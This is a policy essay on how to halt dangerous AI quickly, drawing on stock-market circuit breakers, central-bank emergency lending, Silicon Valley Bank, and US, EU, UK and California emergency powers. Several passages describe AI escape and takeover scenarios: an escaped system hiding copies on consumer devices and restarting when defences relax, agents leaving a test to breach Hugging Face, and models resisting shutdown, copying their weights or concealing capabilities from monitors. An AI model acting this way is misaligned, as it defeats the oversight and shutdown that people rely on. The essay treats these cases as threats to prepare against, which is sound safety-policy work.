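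Adversarial cases can also need a fast response. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes, before it has set up copies of itself elsewhere, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and switch off. This case belongs on the ladder because it is adversarial, but waiting for approval could waste the best opportunity to stop the system. The first step of the ladder therefore has to be almost as fast as a circuit breaker, either because it is automatic or because someone on duty can take it alone.

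Whether an agent is malfunctioning or hostile matters more for ending a response than for starting one. Disconnecting the agent makes sense in either case. Reconnecting it automatically may be fine after a malfunction, but could give a hostile system another chance. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile system that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when people relax their defences.

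The company with the three o'clock alarm doesn't need to know the cause before it acts. It could cut the connection automatically and require a person to restore it after an investigation has found the cause. Restoring the connection automatically after two hours without a response would be the wrong design here, even though automatic expiry sensibly protects against a forgotten shutdown. If the company worried about long outages, it could call a second manager after ten minutes and a third after twenty.

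Keeping a service cut off while engineers rule out sabotage makes accidents more disruptive. Customers might lose the service for a day even though no sabotage occurred. That could be unacceptable for a hospital's AI system, so the hospital would need a backup that the cut doesn't affect.

### When confirmation is a formality

A person who approves every alarm adds delay but no protection. In the earlier example where a false response causes a loss of 100, such a person would catch no false alarms and would be too late in 30% of real events. The expected loss would be 120, compared with 90 for full automation and 55 for an official who checks each alarm.

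Even trained people can approve a computer's mistake when they have little time to check it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the operators had waited.

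Time pressure is only part of the reason people fail to catch a computer's errors. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid sometimes followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. They also missed problems the aid failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people who had no aid. A laboratory task isn't an emergency, but the participants had the information they needed to catch the errors.

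The American officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could do so within minutes because they had independent sensor data to check and knew that a real attack was unlikely. The Patriot crew had much less to go on. Confirmation can still be more than a formality when the deadline is short, but there is time only for checks that someone has already prepared.

An AI company should give the duty manager something to check besides the alarm. If the alarm comes from an AI monitor reading activity logs, she could look at a network meter that the company's AI systems can't alter. She should also be able to approve or refuse without risking her job. Otherwise her decision may depend mainly on whether she thinks her employer would be angrier about losing a model or a night of sales.

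The company can find out whether she is really deciding by mixing test alarms with real ones, including some false alarms that she could catch by checking the meter. If she approves 19 out of 20 of these false alarms, the company's value for *e* is 5%, regardless of the value used in its emergency plan.

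## Choosing a response that buys time: market halts and emergency lending

Cutting an AI company's connection for two hours gives people time to find out whether an agent is stealing a model. Financial regulators have long used similar measures. When share prices collapse, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, and when depositors run on a bank, the central bank can lend it cash. Neither measure determines what the shares are worth or whether the bank should survive.

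Most preparation shortens the decision time, but a response that buys time lengthens the intervention window. Take the agency that needs 58 days to decide if it is unprepared and 15.5 if it is prepared, and suppose the window is 30 days (all these figures are invented). The agency could prepare a 30-day halt that stops the danger from growing. If it starts the halt on day 15.5, the window ends on day 60 instead of day 30, which leaves time for the full 58-day process. For a halt of length *h*, the agency needs

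*F* ≤ *W* and *T* ≤ *W* + *h*

It still has to start the halt within the original window, and the halt has to last at least 28 days, but the only decision it has to make quickly is whether to halt.

### Stopping the market

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that the disorder had in effect halted the market. It wanted exchanges to design coordinated halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the US exchanges and their industry advisers.

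The exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12%, would halt trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would halt it for two. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the lower threshold to 350 points in 1997, but that October a drop of only 4.54% halted trading. When the market reopened half an hour later, prices kept falling, and within 24 minutes they reached the upper threshold, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

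In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%. That was too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes. The current rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies.

| Fall since the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 pm or later |
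| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

Exchanges needed almost 25 years and several mistakes to arrive at these numbers, with daily prices going back decades to help them.

### The halts of March 2020

The current thresholds were first triggered in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days.

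| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am, one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. The halts stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. CME, which runs the main market in share-index futures (contracts to buy or sell at a future date), was slower than the other exchanges. Its staff halted trading manually after hearing the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

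The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the exchanges were judging their own rule, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, normally the most volatile part of the day, so prices might have settled anyway. As Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the MIT economist Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports mixed results. Volatility and trading costs rose just after reopening, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

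A fifteen-minute halt gives traders time to read the news and look for buyers, but it is too short for a government to make policy. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates to nearly zero the day before the third halt and announced emergency lending the day after it. Those measures, rather than the halts, gave companies weeks to adjust.

### Halting securities one at a time

On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. When the day began, nearly half of the securities these funds held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders struggled to tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices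 plunged. Each halt lasted five minutes. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that this was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds reopened and quickly halted again.

The market-wide breaker never went off, although it probably should have. The published S&P 500 fell only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. A large fund that tracks the same index fell 7.8%, and its holdings were down 8% at current prices, according to the SEC staff report reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A trigger for AI that relied on each company's last published test results could miss a sudden change for the same reason.

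Separate halts can still be useful. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share but helps stop trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. The difficulty in August 2015 was that the funds kept trading while much of what they held had not started trading.

### China's four-day breaker

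China's CSI 300 share index lost 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator responded with a circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1.12 pm. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1.33 pm the market had closed for the day. On 7 January the first halt came at 9.42 am, and the fall reached 7% only one minute after trading resumed, as DW reported. Shanghai share prices ended that day 12% below their end-of-December level, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive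 effect" (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

Jian, Zhu and colleagues write in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that no major economic news explains the falls. That is debatable, since weak manufacturing figures came out on 4 January and the central bank set a lower exchange rate for the yuan on 7 January. But bad news alone doesn't easily explain why prices fell so fast in the minutes after each halt.

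### The magnet effect

Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as the price approaches a threshold because they fear being unable to sell later. Their selling makes the halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows how this can happen even if nobody panics. In the basic model, set out in Chen, Petukhov and Wang's 2017 draft, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. If the price falls from its opening level *S*₀ to (1 − *α*)*S*₀, the market closes for the rest of the day. An *α* of 0.07, for example, means a 7% fall.

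1. Once the market has closed, an optimist who holds shares with borrowed money can't sell them if the news gets worse, and might be unable to repay the loan. Optimists therefore won't hold shares with borrowed money through a closure.
2. The pessimists have to take on the shares that the optimists no longer want. They will do so only at a price that matches their own gloomier forecast.
3. Optimists know this, so they start to reduce their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold. Prices swing more widely and are more likely to hit it.

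Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $90, and optimists own 80% of the wealth (these figures are invented). Without a breaker, the price is the wealth-weighted average, $98. When a breaker closes the market, the price has to fall to $90, however few pessimists there are. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price without a breaker would be $95, and the drop would be $5 instead of $8. The breaker therefore adds most to volatility when pessimists own a small share of the wealth.

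The 2017 draft assumes a market with no flaws for a halt to correct, so it mainly shows the costs of halting trading. In the published version, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It is more likely to help if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and to harm if investors trade mostly to share risk.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes another way a tight threshold can backfire. Some investors sell before they need the money, in case everyone else wants to sell later. If prices can fall only slightly before trading stops, selling early costs little, so more investors do it.

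The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that S&P 500 futures prices from 2013 to 2020 became more volatile, at an accelerating rate, as the market moved closer to a threshold. But markets often become more volatile during large falls even without a breaker. To account for this, Jian and colleagues compared the days when China's breaker was in force with a period that had no breaker but included a fall large enough to trigger one. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold only when the breaker existed, while ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same. This is better evidence of a magnet effect, although the breaker lasted only four days.

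The American record is mostly evidence against a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster because a halt is near. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but recovered before reaching 7%, the threshold for the first halt. On the four days with halts, it fell further after reopening but never reached the next threshold, 13%. *Circuit breakers and market quality* finds that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. On 16 March the market reached the 7% threshold in one second, which left no time for a magnet effect during normal trading hours.

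Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. After the first halt, American investors knew that prices would have to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, which would last only 15 minutes. In Shanghai, a further fall of two points would stop trading until the next day, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as the market reopened. The American threshold most like China's upper one is 20%, and no US market has come close enough to test it.

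### Lending against collateral

Most banks couldn't repay all their depositors at once, because they have put the money into loans and bonds that take time to sell at a fair price. A bank that stops withdrawals confirms its depositors' fears, so central banks buy time by lending it cash instead. The bank can then meet withdrawals while officials find out whether it is only short of cash or has lost too much to repay what it owes.

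The Federal Reserve has three main standing facilities for this, meaning arrangements that exist before a crisis.

| Facility | Who can use it | What the borrower provides | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount window | US banks | Loans or securities as collateral | Overnight to 90 days |
| Swap lines | Central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area | Its own currency | About a week |
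| Standing repo facility | Eligible banks and large securities dealers | US government or government-backed securities | Overnight |

Foreign banks often need dollars, which their own central banks can't create. Under a swap line with the European Central Bank, for example, the Federal Reserve exchanges dollars for euros, and the two agree to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a set date. The European Central Bank lends the dollars to euro-area banks and bears the loss if one fails to repay. Because the contracts already exist, central banks can expand the lending quickly. In March 2023, with Credit Suisse in trouble, they announced on a Sunday that they would offer dollars daily instead of weekly, and began on Monday.

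The standing repo facility lets a bank borrow overnight by selling the Federal Reserve a bond and agreeing to buy it back the next day for slightly more. The Federal Reserve set it up in 2021, partly because overnight borrowing rates had suddenly shot up in September 2019. At the time, officials decided to lend in the market for the first time in about a decade, but a technical fault forced them to cancel the first attempt and try again later that morning.

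Collateral saves time only if the bank pledges it beforehand. Before lending against a package of business loans, the Federal Reserve has to check that the bank owns them and that no other lender has a claim on them, estimate their value and take legal control. It then lends somewhat less than they are worth, in case their value falls. If these checks and legal steps are completed in advance, the bank can ask for cash and receive it the same day. Pledging collateral doesn't commit the bank to borrow or the Federal Reserve to lend, so they can finish the slow work early and still decide later whether to go ahead with a loan.

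### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had access to the discount window when the run on it began on 9 March 2023. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had not tested borrowing there in 2022 and had not made proper arrangements for its collateral. It had pledged only around $5 billion. The bank spent its last day trying to move other assets, some held by another lender, but could not do so quickly enough. It paid out nearly all of the $42 billion that customers requested that day and finished about $1 billion short of cash. It expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning, when California's regulator closed it.

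Better preparation might not have saved the bank. Over two days, customers asked to withdraw more than four fifths of its deposits, and many of its bonds had lost value as interest rates rose. But with more collateral in place, the bank might have met some of Friday's withdrawals, and regulators might have had until the weekend to find a buyer. A few days would have been valuable even if the bank had still failed.

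Officials designed a new emergency lending programme over the weekend and announced it that Sunday. It offered loans of up to a year and accepted eligible bonds as collateral at face value. A bank with a $100 bond that had fallen to $85 could borrow $100 against it, instead of something under $85, and did not need to sell it at a loss. Officials had to invent only the terms, because the Federal Reserve already had the standing authority, staff and systems to lend to banks.

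A flaw in the hurried terms let banks profit from the programme. By late 2023, its interest rate had fallen below what the Federal Reserve paid banks on their deposits, so banks could borrow from the programme and deposit the money back. The Federal Reserve raised the programme's rate in January 2024 and stopped making new loans that March.

### Stigma and moral hazard

Banks that are ready to use a facility may still refuse to. Anyone who finds out that a bank has borrowed at the discount window may assume that it is in trouble. Olivier Armantier and three colleagues estimated in 2015 that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere during the 2007–08 crisis, and 1.26 points more after Lehman Brothers failed.

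The Federal Reserve has tried to make borrowing less of a sign that a bank is in trouble. From December 2007 it auctioned loans to many banks at once and paid out the money a few days later, so a bank could take part without looking desperate. In March 2020, eight of the largest US banks announced together that they would borrow at the discount window, to encourage others to do the same.

The opposite worry is moral hazard, which means that people who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid danger. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so their owners had good reason to check whether the bank was safe. After the authorities protected them in full, large depositors at other banks could expect similar treatment. Lending against bonds at their face value also gave the most help to banks that had lost the most on their bonds.

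The classic answer comes from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who argued that a central bank should lend freely in a panic, but at a high interest rate and only against good collateral. Another answer is to rescue a bank's customers but not its owners. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment, and its senior managers lost their jobs. Defenders of the rescue also argue that a panic is the wrong time to make depositors bear losses, because those losses could bring down sound banks too. That argument is persuasive for the weekend of the rescue, but protecting depositors gives banks and their large depositors less reason to be careful, so strict supervision beforehand becomes more important.

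Measures against moral hazard can make stigma worse. If emergency loans are expensive, for example, banks will take fewer risks that might lead them to need one, but they will also put off asking for one.

An AI company might not report a loss of control because investors would take the report as a sign of incompetence. It would also have less reason to spend money on preventing the next incident if a report led to a pause for the whole industry, because the pause would hold back its competitors too. A regulator could reduce the stigma of a pause by briefly pausing every company a few times a year as a drill. To reduce moral hazard, it could let the other companies restart first and require the company that caused the incident to pay for the investigation.

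### Pausing AI development

The halts of March 2020 stopped trading on every US stock exchange, so prices there couldn't fall until it resumed. A pause at one AI company leaves the others running. Suppose the agency halts the leading developer for 30 days, but a competitor is 20 days behind and working at the same pace. The competitor reaches the same danger on day 50, before the agency has finished its 58-day process. Halting only the leader delays the danger by at most the leader's advantage over the next company, however long the halt lasts.

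A national pause has the same limit if a foreign company is close behind. Even a worldwide pause in training wouldn't stop agents that had already escaped, or models the public was already using. The order therefore has to cover whatever is causing the danger. A pause in training gives people time to study a model that might be too capable, but to stop a runaway agent, they also need to cut off the computers it runs on.

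AI companies could produce their own magnet effect. A company that expects a month's pause once a model reaches a certain score has reason to rush its training run, or to delay the test until the run is finished. Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't help much, because companies would try to guess it and outsiders couldn't check whether the government had applied it fairly. It would be better to make the first pause short, as in US market halts, and set the second threshold well beyond the first. A three-day pause gives a company much less reason to rush than a month-long one.

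Some of the pressure to rush comes from what the trigger measures. According to Vereckey, Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a trigger based on volatility has milder side effects than one based on price. An AI regulator could order the first pause after a sign that control was failing, such as an agent that reached the internet without permission or logs that stopped matching the electricity meter. Companies have good reasons to avoid such failures, whereas a trigger based on test scores would measure something they want to raise.

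The length of the first pause should depend on what people have to do during it. Three days might be enough to check the logs and bring in outside testers, but not to negotiate with another government. If the testers haven't finished, the rule could let the regulator extend the pause once, to two weeks. Any further extension would require a new decision by someone more senior. Without that decision, companies could restart their models, except any that investigators still suspected of working against their overseers.

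Restarting needs practice too. US exchanges test their circuit breakers four times a year. In 2019, while preparing to test how they would reopen on the morning after a 20% fall, they discovered that their plans differed. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. AI companies could practice by stopping a real training run on a regulator's signal, measuring how long the computers took to stop, and then restarting the run from a saved copy. A company that lost a week's work in the drill would know what to fix and would be less likely to resist a real order to stop.

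## Emergency powers over AI developers

A regulator can stop a training run, in a drill or in an emergency, only if the law authorizes it to. Neither the United States nor Britain has a law written for stopping a dangerous AI model. The European Union has one, but it is better suited to acting over months than within days. American officials can stretch older laws to cover this, and in June 2026 they used one against two leading models.

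### What American officials can already do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders first and direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In principle, an official could use it to move computing power away from a dangerous training run. But Congress wrote the law to get things produced, and a court might reject an order to produce less. The law is more useful for gathering information. The Biden administration relied on it for a reporting rule that the government later dropped.

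Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president could use the Act to cut off a foreign company renting American computers for a dangerous project, but it would be hard to apply to a Californian company that had lost control of its own model in its own data centre.

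The Commerce Department can impose export controls without a declared emergency. It usually publishes a rule listing the products that companies need a licence to export, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular product, which can take effect at once. The 2018 law that authorises these controls exempts such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from most of the usual court review.

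### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter of this kind at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026, three days after it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to HEAL Security (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them.

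The letter concerned foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the details of the suspension for other developers. The Commerce Department ended the directive after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

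An existing power can therefore work within hours once officials have decided to use it. But this one was poorly suited to the job. The order stopped American customers from using the models, although it didn't mention them, and Anthropic's American staff could still have run and trained the models internally. It would not have required anyone to switch off an AI system that was out of control inside the company.

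The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so outsiders could not judge the reasons for it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Europe and Britain

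The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. If those tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the Union as a whole, it can tell the company to reduce that risk. It can also tell a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

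Testing a model, discussing the results with the company and preparing a decision that will hold up in court could easily take months. The Commission's power also applies only to the European market, so withdrawing a model from sale there doesn't stop it from running in California.

The EU may do better at detection. Its code of practice calls for companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. California's current law allows 15 days.

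Britain's main emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament. Ministers must be satisfied that an emergency is happening or about to happen, that the regulations are urgently needed, and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak. Parliament has seven days to approve the regulations, which lapse after 30 days. No government has used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

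The Act covers threats to human life and to supplies of food, energy and money, so it would probably cover an AI system attacking the power grid. It might not cover a system that had only started to deceive its developer, though that may be the best time to stop it. Ministers would have to write the regulations during the crisis, and they could not enforce them against a data centre abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute, which might give the first warning, tests models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

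### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order an AI company to slow or stop a system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. CISA can currently issue emergency security orders to other civilian federal agencies, but not to private companies.

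The bill covers an AI system only if its developer used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. TechTarget (2026) expects these conditions to limit the bill to major developers. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the bill could miss a powerful model that was cheap to train, but the Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. Unless the Secretary changed the definition, the bill would also exclude a company that sold nothing and used its model only for its own AI research, which could be the most important company to cover in a takeoff.

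The Secretary could give an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred.

1. The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It did something that its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
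4. It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The fourth condition is about as broad as the Senate definition that Stix and colleagues criticised. Read literally, it could cover a sales agent that starts offering unauthorised discounts to get better reviews. But the bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Anadolu Agency notes that the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, might therefore not have activated the law. Lawyers could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing",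 and in July there were only three days to argue the point.

Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't mention training. An order to "shut down" a system might cover a training run, but a company could argue that an unfinished model isn't yet a system.

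Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. The company would then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits or inspections. Preserving the weights makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse and lets investigators examine the model.

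A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts, and governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

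Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with revenue of just $500 million a year, 25 days of fines at $20 million would equal a year's revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year (an illustrative figure) would take in $20 million in about three and a half hours, so it might prefer paying the fine to losing a race. The Secretary could impose fines only after a hearing, but could also ask the Attorney General to go to court while the violation was under way.

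On 6 August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill isn't yet law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### California's recommendations

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to build a kill switch for their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025). He changed his mind about the kill switch after the AI breaches of summer 2026, and on 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

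The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out in mid-November. Under California's proposal, state officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

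The state would step in only if the company wasn't already containing the danger. This defers to the people who know the system best, but officials would also have to verify quickly whether the company's containment was working. A company might believe it was containing an escaped agent when it had missed a copy, much as OpenAI at first missed one version of its model in July.

The shutdown plans are more thorough than those in the federal bill. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would prepare them with their cloud providers, and the plans would cover stopping training and disabling autonomous agents. Independent evaluators would check them. In the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which supports the proposals, Rob Wiblin adds that companies would have to test how a shutdown could fail. For example, the model might resist or copy its weights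 elsewhere, or an outsider might get hold of the shutdown controls.

Companies would have to report most serious safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Any loss of control would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings. The report also suggests that the state might assign evaluators to companies, because an evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has reason to be lenient. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes a METR employee who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

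The recommendations also include a power to limit AI research done by AI, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists among the main proposals. Companies would report every quarter how much computing power they devoted to this research, and the state could cap its share. A cap would slow the takeoff, so it could lengthen many intervention windows at once. It would work only if the law defined AI research clearly enough that companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabeling the work.

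None of this has legal force yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin notes that Becerra didn't mention the cap.

The law's effective date matters as much as its content. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after the intelligence explosion that the AI Futures Project forecasts. The legislature could make the law effective on the day the governor signs it, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats, but the higher threshold could let a few of them demand a weaker law in return for their votes. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended, or around the end of May if the session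 finished at the end of February.

### The White House accord and the channel to China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported, and gives nobody the authority to stop a model. At best, it would let the government learn of a problem sooner, if the auditors notice it and the companies let them report it.

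Four days earlier, the United States had announced regular talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could save time when an incident crosses a border, as the Medicare breach did. But officials in Washington have to know about an incident before they can warn Beijing. Even if the channel carries a message in minutes, it will save little time if an American company can wait 15 days to report the incident to its own government.

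### Which parts of the decision each power shortens

The table compares the powers to give orders. The speeds are rough estimates, counted from when the decision-maker has the evidence.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Likely speed | Duration | Review | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter, existing | Security concern about exports or foreign access | Commerce Department | Hours to days | Until withdrawn; 18 days in June 2026 | Very limited | Authorisation |
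| EU AI Act, existing | Breach of the rules or serious concern about a Union-wide risk | European Commission | Weeks to months | Until the Commission or a court ends it | EU courts, which can suspend the decision | Detection, verification, authorisation |
| British Civil Contingencies Act, existing | Serious emergency that other laws can't handle in time | Ministers | Days | 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations | Parliament within seven days; courts | Authorisation |
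| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Listed incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Hours to days | No limit | Secretary, then a federal appeals court; must obey while asking the Secretary to reconsider | Authorisation, execution |
| California's recommendations, proposed | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control, if the company isn't acting | State officials | Hours to days | Until the imminent danger passes | Courts, which can suspend the order | Detection, verification, authorisation, execution |

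None of these powers removes the need to deliberate. An official with full legal authority still has to choose between disabling one capability and shutting down a system that hospitals use. With standing authority, the agency that takes 58 days to decide would still need 44.5 days.

The reporting deadlines could matter more than the power to give orders. If OpenAI had reported its alert of 27 June 2026, California would have heard by 29 June under a 48-hour rule, nine days before the agents reached the internet. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, the government would have heard by 12 July, the second day of the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff let the test continue, and a company won't report a loss of control that it hasn't recognised. The state would probably have needed its own evaluator at the company, or a rule that made the alert itself reportable.

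### Whether an order would come in time

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use the Kill Switch Act to deal immediately with a cyber intrusion, and that officials are far more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*).

He is probably right about incidents like July's. While the agents were inside Hugging Face, no official knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI began containment on the day it made the connection, so an order would have saved no time. The duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism might have helped, because the company could have used the mechanism without waiting for the government. A government order is more useful in a slower crisis in which the company refuses to act, perhaps because a competitor is close behind.

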